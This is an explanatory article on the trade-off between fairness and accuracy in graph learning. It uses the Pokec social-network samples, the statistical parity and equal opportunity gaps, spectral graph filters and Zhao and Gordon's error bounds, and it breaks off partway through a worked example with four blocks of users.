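# The trade-off between fairness and accuracy in graph learning, and what spectral analysis shows about it

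## Graph classifiers, group disparity and graph frequencies

A graph classifier predicts something about each member of a network from that member's own record and the records of its neighbours. People tend to form ties within their own social group, so predictions that rely on neighbours' records can differ between groups. Correcting this difference may make the predictions less accurate. Researchers disagree about how large the loss of accuracy has to be and what determines it.

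### The Pokec task

Much of the evidence comes from Pokec, a Slovak social network. Stanford's SNAP repository distributes public data covering the whole network as of 2012, with 1,632,803 users, 30.6 million friendships, and anonymised profiles that include gender, age, hobbies and education. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, took two samples from these data, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, each consisting of users from the two major regions of one province. The task is to predict each user's working field (the label, y). The predictions should not depend on the user's region (the sensitive attribute, s).

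Both s and y take two values, and papers differ in how they describe the way the many working fields were reduced to two. *FairGP* (2024) keeps classes 0 and 1 and merges every higher class into class 1, whereas *FairSample* (2024) describes the task as predicting whether a user is a student. Neither value of y is obviously a benefit in the way that a loan or a job offer is. Pokec is best understood as a stand-in that can show whether a method equalises predictions between two groups, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone in Slovakia was treated unfairly.

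Several later experiments use reduced versions with roughly a tenth of the users, including the experiments in *Fairness-aware Optimal Graph Filter Design* (Kose, Shen and Mateos, 2023). *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) still uses reduced samples with the same attribute and label. The figures below for the full samples come from Dai and Wang, and those for the reduced samples come from Kose, Shen and Mateos.

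| | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|
| Users, full sample | 67,797 | 66,569 |
| Links, full sample | 882,765 | 729,129 |
| Links between regions | 39,804 (4.5%) | 31,515 (4.3%) |
| Ratio of larger to smaller region | 1.84 | 2.46 |
| Users, reduced sample | 7,659 | 6,185 |
| Users by region, reduced sample | 4,851 and 2,808 | 4,040 and 2,145 |
| Users by label, reduced sample | 3,856 and 3,803 | 3,432 and 2,753 |

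For the same full samples, *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) lists only 617,958 and 517,047 links, about 70 percent of Dai and Wang's totals. Friendships in Pokec run in one direction and need not be mutual, so the most likely explanation is that some researchers count a mutual pair as one link and others count it as two.

Nearly all friendships in Pokec-z are between users in the same region. About 65 percent of users live in the larger region and 35 percent in the smaller one, so if they chose friends without regard to region, about 46 percent of links would cross between the two. The actual share is 4.5 percent. This tendency of linked nodes to share an attribute or a label is called homophily.

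### Averaging over neighbours

Predicting the working field is a node classification task. The classifier receives the features of every node, all the links, and the labels of some nodes, and predicts the remaining labels. Dai and Wang supplied just 500 labels for each Pokec sample, so information from neighbours is useful because it helps the classifier learn from few labels.

The simplest way to use neighbours is to average their features. Let A be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share a link and a 0 if they do not. Let dᵢ be the degree of node i, meaning its number of links, and let D be the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. The normalised adjacency matrix is

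Â = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2),

so each link between i and j has the weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). If X holds the features, one row per node, then one step of neighbour averaging is

R = ÂX.

Row i of R is the sum of xⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ) over all neighbours j of node i. If every node has the same degree, this is the mean of the neighbours' features. Otherwise, it is a weighted sum in which neighbours with more links count for less.

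Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built the graph convolutional network (GCN) around this step. The GCN is the standard simple case of a graph neural network (GNN), a model that repeatedly combines each node's representation with those of its neighbours. A GCN layer adds a link from each node to itself, so that the node's own features enter the average. It then takes the average, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function. Two layers bring in information from neighbours of neighbours.

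Without the averaging, a GCN is an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), which predicts each user's working field from that user's own profile. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the averaging but removes the nonlinear functions between layers. The simplified model's accuracy was comparable to that of the full GCN on many tasks. This is a good reason to study the averaging step by itself, since it is linear and can be analyzed exactly.

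In a network like Pokec, averaging over a user's neighbors in the graph mostly means averaging over users from the same region. Dai and Wang expected this to make representations within a region more alike, and they measured larger gaps between regions for a GCN than for an MLP. Researchers disagree about whether averaging creates such gaps or only passes them on.

### Two measures of disparity

Let ŷ be the predicted label, with 1 for a positive prediction. Two measures dominate the literature. The statistical parity gap compares the shares of the two groups that receive a positive prediction:

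ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = −1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|.

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among members whose recorded label is positive:

ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = −1) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 users from each of two regions, with these results:

| Region | Recorded label | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = −1 | positive | 48 | 12 |
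| s = −1 | negative | 12 | 28 |
| s = 1 | positive | 28 | 12 |
| s = 1 | negative | 12 | 48 |

The classifier predicts a positive label for 48 + 12 = 60 of the 100 users in the first region and 28 + 12 = 40 of the 100 in the second, so ΔSP = |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20. Among users whose recorded label is positive, it correctly labels 48 of 60 in the first region and 28 of 40 in the second, so ΔEO = |0.80 − 0.70| = 0.10. It is correct for 152 of the 200 users, an accuracy of 76 percent.

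ΔSP and ΔEO can disagree. In this example, 60 percent of the first region and 40 percent of the second have a positive recorded label, a base rate gap of 20 points. A classifier that made no mistakes would have a ΔEO of zero but a ΔSP of 20 points. Partly for this reason, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, for settings where the positive label marks an advantage, such as college admission. Equal opportunity ignores false positives, however, and in the table 30 percent of the truly negative users in the first region get a positive prediction, against 20 percent in the second. ΔSP and ΔEO are both absolute values, so neither shows which group has the higher rate.

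Any claim about fairness needs an accuracy figure beside it, because a classifier can have small gaps and still be inaccurate. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer selects either all of each group or none of it, so both gaps are zero. On the reduced Pokec samples, always predicting the more common label would be right for only 50.3 percent of users in Pokec-z and 55.5 percent in Pokec-n.

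When models are compared on both accuracy and fairness, there is often no single best one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model beats on both at once. In Qian and colleagues' results on Pokec-z, for example, the GCN reached 69.4 percent accuracy with a ΔSP of 4.8 points. Dai and Wang's FairGNN, which trains the classifier against an adversary trained to predict the sensitive attribute, reached 66.0 percent with 2.4 points. The MLP reached 65.2 percent with 2.8 points, and NIFTY, which uses counterfactual changes to the sensitive attribute, reached 64.5 percent with 3.5 points.

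On average, the GCN and FairGNN form the Pareto front. Moving from the GCN to FairGNN improves parity by 2.4 points but lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. The MLP and NIFTY fall behind the front because FairGNN is both more accurate and closer to parity. But Qian and colleagues report a spread for FairGNN of 2.1 points on accuracy and 1.5 on ΔSP, so its lead over the plain MLP could easily be noise, and the front is less certain than the averages make it look.

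### Graph frequencies

Spectral analysis can separately describe how averaging affects region and working field. It treats each as a graph signal, meaning one number per node, and measures how quickly the signal changes from neighbour to neighbour.

A small example graph has six users. Users 1, 2 and 3 live in one region and are all friends with each other. Users 4, 5 and 6 live in the other region and are also all friends with each other. Three friendships link the regions, between users 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. Each user has three friends, and the graph has nine links.

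Coding the regions as 1 and −1 gives the signal s = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), which is fairly smooth because only three of the nine links join different values. The signal t = (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1) changes rapidly because seven of the nine links join different values.

Averaging s over neighbours gives user 1 the value 1/3, because two of user 1's friends have the value 1 and one has −1. Every other value of s also shrinks to a third of its size, so the signal keeps its shape. Averaging t gives −1/3 at user 1 and 1 at user 3, whose original value was −1.

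The matrix behind this difference is the normalised Laplacian,

L = I − Â,

where I is the identity matrix. L subtracts from each node's value the average over its neighbours. An eigenvector of L is a signal v that L merely rescales, so that Lv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. The region signal is one: averaging leaves s/3, so Ls = s − s/3 = (2/3)s, and its eigenvalue is 2/3.

As Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012), in *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*, explain, the eigenvalues behave like frequencies. For an eigenvector v of length one,

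λ = Σ (vᵢ/√dᵢ − vⱼ/√dⱼ)²,

with the sum running over all links. A low λ belongs to a pattern that changes little across links, and a high λ to one that changes a great deal. On a connected graph the values run from 0 to at most 2, and they reach 2 only if the nodes fall into two sets with every link running from one set to the other. The pattern at frequency zero is proportional to √dᵢ, which makes it constant only where all nodes have equal degrees, as they do among the six users.

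A graph with N nodes has N eigenvectors that are mutually perpendicular and of length one. With these as the columns of a matrix V, the graph Fourier transform (GFT) of a signal z is

z̃ = Vᵀz.

Each entry of z̃ is the amount of one pattern in the signal, and multiplying z̃ by V recovers the signal. The squared entries add up to the squared length of z, so we can measure the share of a signal's energy at each frequency. All the energy of s is at frequency 2/3. For t, one ninth of the energy is at 2/3 and eight ninths is at 5/3, the highest frequency in this graph.

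A graph filter multiplies each frequency component by a chosen factor. If h̃₁ to h̃_N are the factors, then

z_out = V diag(h̃₁, …, h̃_N) Vᵀ z_in.

The formula transforms the signal, rescales each component by a factor, and transforms the result back. The signal is unchanged if every factor is 1 and erased if every factor is 0. Kose and colleagues describe erasing it as fair but undesirable, because no utility is left. This is the same trivial solution as the classifier that gives everyone the same answer.

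Neighbour averaging turns out to be a filter too. Since Â = I − L, any eigenvector of L with eigenvalue λ satisfies

Âv = v − λv = (1 − λ)v.

Averaging multiplies the component at frequency λ by 1 − λ. The six-user graph has four distinct frequencies. The last column of the table gives the factor when each user is also linked to themselves, as in a GCN.

| Frequency λ | A pattern over users 1 to 6 | Factor 1 − λ | Factor with self-links |
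|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| 2/3 | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 5/3 | 1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0 | −2/3 | −1/4 |

Plain averaging removes patterns in the middle of the frequency range, where λ = 1. It keeps the low end and much of the high end, but reverses the sign of the high end. In this small graph, the highest-frequency pattern keeps 2/3 of its size, while the region pattern keeps only 1/3. With self-links, the region pattern keeps 1/2 and the highest-frequency patterns keep 1/4. A second round of averaging reduces these to 1/4 and 1/16. In this sense, a GCN favours low frequencies, or is a low-pass filter. Wu and colleagues proved that self-links always lower the top frequency. On Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, it fell from 2 to about 1.5.

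Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the use of "frequency" for graphs, because classical frequency depends on shifting a signal along a line or a grid, and general graphs have no such shift. They also argue that a lower top eigenvalue does not by itself make a GCN low-pass, and prefer to derive that behaviour from how information passes between neighbours. But they accept that the eigenvectors form a valid basis, and the factor 1 − λ requires only that. A more serious limit is that self-links change the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues when degrees are unequal, so on Pokec the two factor columns would not line up pattern by pattern as they do here.

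Homophily makes signals smooth. If friends tend to share a region and a line of work, both signals have much of their energy at low frequencies, where averaging preserves it. Spectral overlap is the degree to which s and y have their energy at the same frequencies. Suppose users 1 and 2 have the label 1 and the other four have −1. Then four ninths of the label's energy is at 2/3, the frequency of the region signal. A filter that removes this frequency makes the average of any signal equal in the two regions, but it also removes four ninths of the label's energy.

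### Four views of the cost

Researchers explain the loss of accuracy in four ways. The first, which goes back to Hardt and colleagues' remarks on statistical parity, is that the loss is unavoidable wherever base rates differ between groups, because a perfect classifier would then select the groups at different rates. The second, drawn from signal processing, is that the loss depends on how much the spectra of the sensitive attribute and the label overlap. Kose and colleagues found that the spectra of region and working field on Pokec are similar, but that region is much stronger at some low frequencies, and they built filters to exploit the difference. Many developers of fairness methods instead attribute the loss to crude methods and hold that better ones can preserve both accuracy and fairness. Qian and colleagues question how the trade-off is measured, since weak datasets and inconsistent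 ways of choosing the final model can create the appearance of a trade-off or hide a real one.

These views are partly compatible. A limit on ΔSP, for example, does not imply a limit on ΔEO. They differ on whether the graph adds disparity or only passes on disparity already in the features and labels, whether a fair classifier should keep or suppress low frequencies, and whether overlap, measured in advance, predicts how much accuracy a fairness method will lose.

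## The case that equal selection rates have an unavoidable cost

A classifier that satisfies statistical parity cannot be perfectly accurate when base rates differ between groups, as Hardt and colleagues noted. Zhao and Gordon (2019) worked out the minimum error that parity requires in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Their argument uses little more than counting and holds for every classifier, whatever its features, architecture or amount of training data.

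### From base rates to errors

Within one group, each false positive adds one to the number of members predicted positive, and each false negative takes one away. The number of predicted positives therefore differs from the number of recorded positives by the false positives minus the false negatives. The number of errors is the false positives plus the false negatives, which cannot be smaller than that difference. Dividing by the size of the group gives

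e ≥ |q − b|,

where e is the group's error rate, q is the share of its members predicted positive, and b is the share whose recorded label is positive.

With two groups, 1 and 2, the distance from b₁ to b₂ is at most the length of a detour through q₁ and q₂:

|b₁ − b₂| ≤ |b₁ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₂| + |q₂ − b₂|.

The left side is the base rate gap. On the right, the middle term is ΔSP and the outer terms are at most e₁ and e₂, so

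e₁ + e₂ ≥ base rate gap − ΔSP.

Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. No larger bound holds in every case. For example, if the label and the sensitive attribute coincide, the gap is 1. A classifier that labels everyone positive then satisfies parity, and its error rates are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, which add up to exactly the gap.

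Zhao and Gordon extended the bound to methods that try to hide group membership from an adversary, as FairGNN does. These methods learn representations of people that look alike across groups. The total variation distance between the groups' representations is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that a representation falls in any given set. A classifier that reads only the representation cannot have a ΔSP above this distance, so its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the base rate gap minus the distance. The better the representation hides the group, the higher this bound becomes. In the journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2022), Zhao and Gordon compare the result to an uncertainty principle.

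### The smallest loss for a classifier that knows every label

The bound weighs the two groups equally, but accuracy is measured over all people, so it also depends on the size of each group. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 700 in one group and 300 in the other. In the larger group, 350 people (50 percent) have a positive label, and in the smaller group, 60 (20 percent) do. A classifier with access to every label could classify all 1,000 people correctly. To satisfy parity, it must use the same selection rate for both groups, and the most accurate way to do this is to use the rate that changes the fewest correct answers.

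| Share selected in both groups | Errors in the larger group | Errors in the smaller group | Sum of the error rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 90 | 0.30 | 91% |
| 35% | 105 | 45 | 0.30 | 85% |
| 20% | 210 | 0 | 0.30 | 79% |

The two groups' error rates add up to 0.30 in every row, which equals the base rate gap, so all three classifiers meet Zhao and Gordon's bound exactly. Their accuracy differs by up to 12 points because an error rate of 30 percent means 210 misclassified people in one group and 90 in the other.

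The same reasoning works for any two groups. Moving the common selection rate a little closer to the larger group's base rate always saves more errors there than it causes in the smaller group. The cheapest choice is therefore to select both groups at the larger group's base rate, which leaves the larger group free of errors. The loss is

cost floor = smaller group's share of the population × base rate gap.

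Here the minimum accuracy loss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 points. If the two groups are equally large, the minimum is half the base rate gap, and any selection rate between the two base rates achieves it. Allowing some disparity lowers the minimum, because the classifier only has to remove the part of the gap that exceeds the permitted ΔSP. With a ΔSP of 10 points, it could select 50 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one, which would produce 60 errors and reduce accuracy by 6 points.

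In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) prove a version for any number of groups and classes. They credit Zhao and Gordon with the case of two groups and two labels.

### Floors for published datasets

Calculating the floor requires only four counts of people, one for each combination of group and label. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) reports these counts for Pokec and for three networks of people extracted from the knowledge graphs YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, where links represent relationships such as parent and child. In YAGO and DBpedia, the task is to distinguish people in politics, government or academia from people in arts and entertainment, and the sensitive attribute is Western or non-Western nationality. In Wikidata, the task is to identify politicians, and the sensitive attribute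 is gender.

Qian and colleagues give the counts for two networks they built from Twitter accounts. In Occupation, the classifier has to tell psychologists from computer scientists without depending on gender. In Sport, it has to tell basketball players from baseball players without depending on race.

The floors below follow from these counts. "Positive" means the label coded 1, and the counts leave out people whose label or sensitive attribute is missing.

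| Dataset | People counted | Positive, larger group | Positive, smaller group | Smaller group's share | Cost floor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 57,200 | 48.6% | 46.5% | 21.2% | 0.4 |
| Pokec-n, reduced | 6,185 | 43.4% | 46.7% | 34.7% | 1.1 |
| Pokec-z, reduced | 7,659 | 48.5% | 51.7% | 36.7% | 1.2 |
| DBpedia | 3,257 | 67.1% | 54.6% | 47.8% | 6.0 |
| Wikidata | 85,725 | 77.0% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 10.2 |
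| Occupation | 6,951 | 15.7% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 16.6 |
| Sport | 3,508 | 92.3% | 6.8% | 49.7% | 42.5 |

Parity unavoidably lowers accuracy by about one point on Pokec and by far more on Sport. Even a classifier that knew every player's sport could classify only 57.5 percent of players correctly under exact parity, which is only slightly better than the 50.3 percent it would get by always guessing the more common sport.

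Wikidata has a much larger base rate gap than Occupation but a lower minimum overall error, because women make up only 18 percent of the people counted. The way to reach parity with the fewest errors is to label 77 percent of women as politicians when 21 percent are, which misclassifies about 8,700 of the 15,684 women and no men. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can stay small while the error for a minority group is large.

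The floor also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Sasaki's counts for the full Pokec-z sample cover only 6,728 of 67,796 users and imply a floor of 2.3 points, twice that of the reduced sample. For the full Pokec-n sample, the floor falls to 0.5 points. All these figures measure agreement with recorded labels, which may be biased.

### Why the floor does not predict the measured loss

The formula does not use any property of the graph, so rewiring every friendship in Pokec would leave its floor at 1.2 points. By Sasaki's measures, YAGO is more homophilous than Wikidata in both the sensitive attribute (0.87 versus 0.80) and the label (0.97 versus 0.44), yet its floor is less than a twentieth as high. The floor is also the same for a GCN and an MLP trained on the same people, so it cannot explain why one model has larger gaps or loses more accuracy when a fairness method corrects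 it.

The bound is also loose for classifiers that already make many mistakes. In the earlier example of 200 users in two regions, the base rate gap and ΔSP were both 20 points, so the bound on the sum of the error rates was zero, while the actual sum was 0.48. Likewise, Qian and colleagues' GCN mislabels about 31 percent of users in Pokec-z, far more than the minimum of one or two percent that parity requires.

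Zhao and Gordon's own experiment shows how loose the bound can be. They used the Adult dataset of US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The base rates were 31.0 percent for men and 11.3 percent for women, a gap of 19.7 points. They trained a neural network with an adversary and gradually increased the adversary's weight. The last column below is the base rate gap minus ΔSP.

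| Adversary's weight | Overall error | ΔSP | Sum of the error rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7% | 18.9 points | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points | 0.360 | 0.169 |

With a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the disparity and raised the overall error by only 0.9 points. A perfectly accurate classifier would have lost 5.4 points of accuracy to reach the same ΔSP of 3.2 points, because it would have had to close 16.5 points of the 19.7-point gap in base rates by changing predictions for women, who are 32.7 percent of the sample. The imperfect classifier lost less because it was already making errors, and training could shift some of those errors to different people instead of adding new ones. Raising the weight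 from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points, with almost no gain in parity. The base rates don't explain that further loss, which came from the training method.

So the formula sets a minimum for the total error under parity, and this equals the loss of accuracy only for a classifier that would otherwise be perfect. Xian and colleagues give an example in which parity causes no loss of accuracy. Everyone in one group has a positive label, while in the other group the label is a coin flip that no feature helps to predict, so the base rates are 100 and 50 percent. Labelling everyone positive satisfies parity and is as accurate as any classifier can be. With groups of equal size, its error is 25 percent, exactly the minimum the formula gives, but none of that error is due to parity.

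### Equal opportunity has no such floor

A perfect classifier has a ΔEO of zero whatever the base rates. It also satisfies equalised odds, a stricter condition that requires each group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to avoid the earlier bound. Its method makes the groups' representations alike separately for people with positive labels and people with negative labels, instead of across everyone at once.

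A short calculation shows why this works. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the same in both groups. A group with base rate b then has the selection rate bt + (1 − b)f, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

ΔSP = base rate gap × |t − f|.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a classifier with equalised odds never has a larger ΔSP than the base rate gap. A perfect classifier has a true positive rate t of 1 and a false positive rate f of 0, so its ΔSP equals the gap and the lower bound on its errors is zero.

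The same equation shows that parity can hold as well (ΔSP = 0) only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. A classifier with t equal to f selects people without regard to their label. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches this conclusion and illustrates it with an invented bank that screens 8,000 mortgage applications. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young workers would repay on time. In one case, the bank selects 30 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not, in both groups. This satisfies both parity and equalized odds but classifies 59 percent of applicants correctly, while rejecting everyone would classify 72.5 percent correctly.

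Parity and equal opportunity alone are easier to combine, since equal opportunity does not restrict false positives. In the invented population of 1,000, selecting half of each group adds 90 false positives to the smaller group but still selects everyone with a positive label, so both ΔSP and ΔEO are zero. This works because the larger group has the higher base rate. In the reduced Pokec-z sample, where the larger region has the lower base rate, the way to reach exact parity with the fewest errors is to predict a negative label for about 90 of the 1,451 recorded positives in the smaller region, which creates a ΔEO of 6.2 points. A method that pushes ΔSP to zero on Pokec-z can therefore make ΔEO worse even with perfect knowledge of the labels.

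### The exact frontier for imperfect classifiers

In practice, features do not determine labels, so the cost depends on how much features reveal about the labels in each group. Xian and colleagues characterise this cost exactly for statistical parity. Their analysis starts from each person's score, the probability that someone with the same features in the same group has a positive label. If a person's score is 0.7, a positive prediction has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, and a negative prediction has a 0.7 chance. If positive predictions are coded as 1 and negative predictions as 0, the expected error is the distance between the score and the prediction.

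Making decisions therefore amounts to moving every score to 0 or 1, and the average distance moved is the error rate. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance needed to turn one distribution into another. For two labels, the minimum error under exact parity is

min over q of Σ wₐ W(scores in group a, decisions with a share q positive),

where wₐ is group a's share of the population and W is the Wasserstein distance. The best common distribution of decisions is a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average that lies as close as possible to all the groups' score distributions at once. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) had established a similar result for predictions of a number, where the cost is the squared error. If every score is already 0 or 1, each distance is just |bₐ − q| and the formula gives the cost floor again.

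The cost of parity is this minimum less the error of the best unconstrained classifier. It is zero if the two groups have the same distribution of scores, but equal base rates alone do not make it zero. In another example from Xian and colleagues, a third of each group has a positive label. The features reveal every label in the first group and nothing about the labels in the second. The best unconstrained classifier selects the positive third of the first group and nobody in the second, where each person is more likely to be negative. If the groups are the same size, its error is 16.7 percent and the minimum under parity is 22.2 percent, so parity adds 5.6 points of error even though the base rates are equal.

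Equal opportunity increases the error even more in this example. The classifier finds all the positives in the first group and none in the second. To equalize these rates, it must reject positives it can identify in the first group, select people in the second group at random, or do some of both. Any mixture raises the error by 16.7 points, to 33.3 percent. A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity without losing accuracy, but this result does not extend to classifiers that have much more information about one group than the other.

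Xian and colleagues also turn the formula into a method. It estimates the scores with a model, finds the best selection rates with a linear program, and converts each group's scores into decisions with the lowest expected error. Its error exceeds the optimum by at most the average discrepancy between the estimated and true class probabilities, summed over the classes. On four benchmarks of census records, crime data and biographies, the method reduced disparity and, given enough data, controlled it almost exactly. Some disparity remained on tasks with many groups and classes, and Xian and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of data on small groups.

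For two labels, the decisions on the frontier have a simple form. An unconstrained classifier selects anyone with a score of at least 1/2. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, build on earlier proofs that the best fair classifier only shifts this threshold for each group. If group 1 would otherwise have the higher rate, the thresholds are

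| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 1/2 + λ/(2w₁) | 1/2 − λ/(2w₂) |
| Equal opportunity | 1/(2 − λ/m₁) | 1/(2 + λ/m₂) |

Here λ is the weight on disparity, and mₐ is the share of the whole population that belongs to group a and has a positive label. Under parity, the smaller group's threshold moves further because each decision changes its selection rate by more. Raising λ from zero traces the whole frontier. Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier from scores and group membership alone. On the Adult data, with logistic regression scores, the estimated frontier had lower error than every fairness method they compared at the same disparity.

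Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show that group-specific thresholds describe the frontier for a much wider range of fairness measures, although for some of them the best rule selects people with lower scores over people with higher scores. The frontier's position depends on the population and the chosen measures of fairness and performance, not on whether a method changes the data, the training or the final predictions. This result strengthens Zhao and Gordon's claim because it also applies to classifiers that are far from perfect.

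The argument assumes a fixed set of information about each person. A GNN uses links between people as well as the features an MLP uses, so their scores differ. Links cannot worsen the frontier, the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates, because a classifier can ignore them. They improve it if they help predict the label. But a trained GNN may be further from its frontier than an MLP is from its own. The published counts for Pokec are not enough to calculate its frontier, because they give one recorded label per user and no scores. Estimating it would require a model of how the label and the sensitive attribute vary over the graph.

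## The case that the cost depends on overlap in the graph spectrum

Kose and colleagues argue that the accuracy lost to fairness depends on how much region and the label overlap in the graph spectrum, because a filter can remove information about region with little loss of accuracy only at frequencies that contribute little to the label. Unlike the minimum loss set by base rates, this loss depends on who is friends with whom.

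### How homophily makes both signals smooth

The argument starts from homophily, which should make both s and y smooth, with their energy concentrated at low frequencies. In *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data*, Navarro, Buciulea and colleagues (2025) make the general point that if a group's members link mostly to each other, the signal marking membership is concentrated at the low frequencies of the Laplacian.

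A short calculation turns homophily into a frequency. Weight each frequency by the share of the signal's energy found there, and call the result the signal's mean frequency. For a signal of 1s and −1s on a graph where every node has the same degree d, each link between different values contributes 4/d to the sum over links that defines λ, and links between equal values contribute nothing. Dividing by the signal's energy gives

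mean frequency = 2 × share of links that join different values.

In the six-user graph, three of the nine links cross between regions, so the mean frequency of region is 2/3, as before. When nodes have different degrees, the formula still holds exactly if we first multiply each node's value by √dᵢ.

*On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) reports that in the full Pokec-n sample, 75 percent of links join users with the same label and 96 percent join users from the same region. The formula gives mean frequencies of about 0.5 for the label and 0.08 for region. Values assigned by coin flips would have a mean frequency of about 1, so both signals are smooth, but region is much smoother. With a mean of 0.08, at most 16 percent of region's energy can lie at frequencies of 0.5 or higher. For the label, the mean shows only that at most half of the energy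 lies at 1 or higher.

Smoothness depends on the attribute as well as the graph. *FairSample* also uses the two Pokec networks with gender as the sensitive attribute, and friendships may not follow gender as closely as they follow region. If more than half of the friendships were between a man and a woman, the mean frequency of gender would exceed 1, and the homophily argument would not apply.

### The Pokec spectra

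Two smooth signals can still differ in which low frequencies they contain. An earlier paper by Kose, Shen and Mateos, *Fairness-Aware Graph Filter Design* (2023), requires that the spectra of s and y not match completely, because otherwise filtering out region would leave too little information for the classifier.

To check the condition, Kose and colleagues computed the Fourier coefficients of region and label on the reduced Pokec-z and Pokec-n samples and plotted them against frequency. In each network, region's coefficients are markedly larger than the label's at only about three low frequencies, out of 7,659 frequencies in Pokec-z and 6,185 in Pokec-n. Elsewhere the two spectra have a similar shape.

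A filter that erases a set of frequencies removes the share of region's energy and the share of the label's energy that lie at those frequencies. In the invented spectrum below, region dominates at one frequency.

| Frequency | Share of region's energy | Share of the label's energy | Label energy lost per point of region removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 5% | 0.08 points |
| 0.2 | 25% | 25% | 1 point |
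| 0.6 | 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| 1.1 | 5% | 40% | 8 points |

Erasing only the lowest frequency removes 60 percent of the region signal and 5 percent of the label signal. Erasing the next one as well raises the totals to 85 percent of region and 30 percent of label. Removing the region signal completely means erasing every frequency, and with them the whole label signal. A filter that starts with the frequencies most specific to region should therefore lose little accuracy at first and increasingly more with each further reduction. This is the strongest reason to think that the loss of accuracy on Pokec could be small even though the spectra of region and label look alike.

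The plots come from two samples of one social network, with the same sensitive attribute and label, so they are narrow evidence for Kose and colleagues' claim that the mismatch is "not just an artifact of these datasets". The comparison is also made by eye and covers only the size of each coefficient, although the sign matters too.

### A network where region can be removed without touching the label

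Consider a network with four equally large blocks of users, one for each combination of region and label. Every user has 16 friends:

- 8 share both the user's region and the user's label;
- 5 share only the region;
- 2 share only the label;
- 1 shares neither.

Thirteen of the 16 friendships stay within a region and ten join users with the same label, so the network is homophilous in both. For region, averaging combines 13 friends who share the user's value with three who have the opposite value, which gives (13 − 3)/16 = 0.625 times the original value. The same calculation for the label gives (10 − 6)/16 = 0.25.

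| Pattern | Sum over a user's 16 friends | Averaging factor 1 − λ | Frequency λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for everyone | 8 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Region, s | 8 + 5 − 2 − 1 = 10 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Label, y | 8 − 5 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of s and y | 8 − 5 − 2 + 1 = 2 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The region and label signals are each an eigenvector, with different frequencies. All other eigenvectors sum to zero within every block, so neither signal has any energy on them. A filter that multiplies region's frequency, 0.375, by 0 and every other frequency by 1 removes region completely and leaves every user's label value unchanged.

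The label and region are both smoother than a random signal, yet their overlap is zero. Two signals can therefore both be low-frequency without using the same frequencies, and only shared frequencies create a conflict for a filter. The filter still has to be selective, because one that erased everything below 0.8 would remove the label along with region.

### Identical magnitudes without correlation

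A different pattern of friendships produces the opposite result with the same four blocks. Suppose a user in the block (s, y) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1) has 9 friends in their own block, 1 in the block that differs in both s and y, and 3 in each of the other two. A user in the block (1, −1) or (−1, 1) has 8 friends in their own block, 2 in the block that differs in both s and y, and 3 in each of the other two. Everyone still has 16 friends.

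Two of the eigenvectors are now

| Block (s, y) | v₁, frequency 0.5 | v₂, frequency 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
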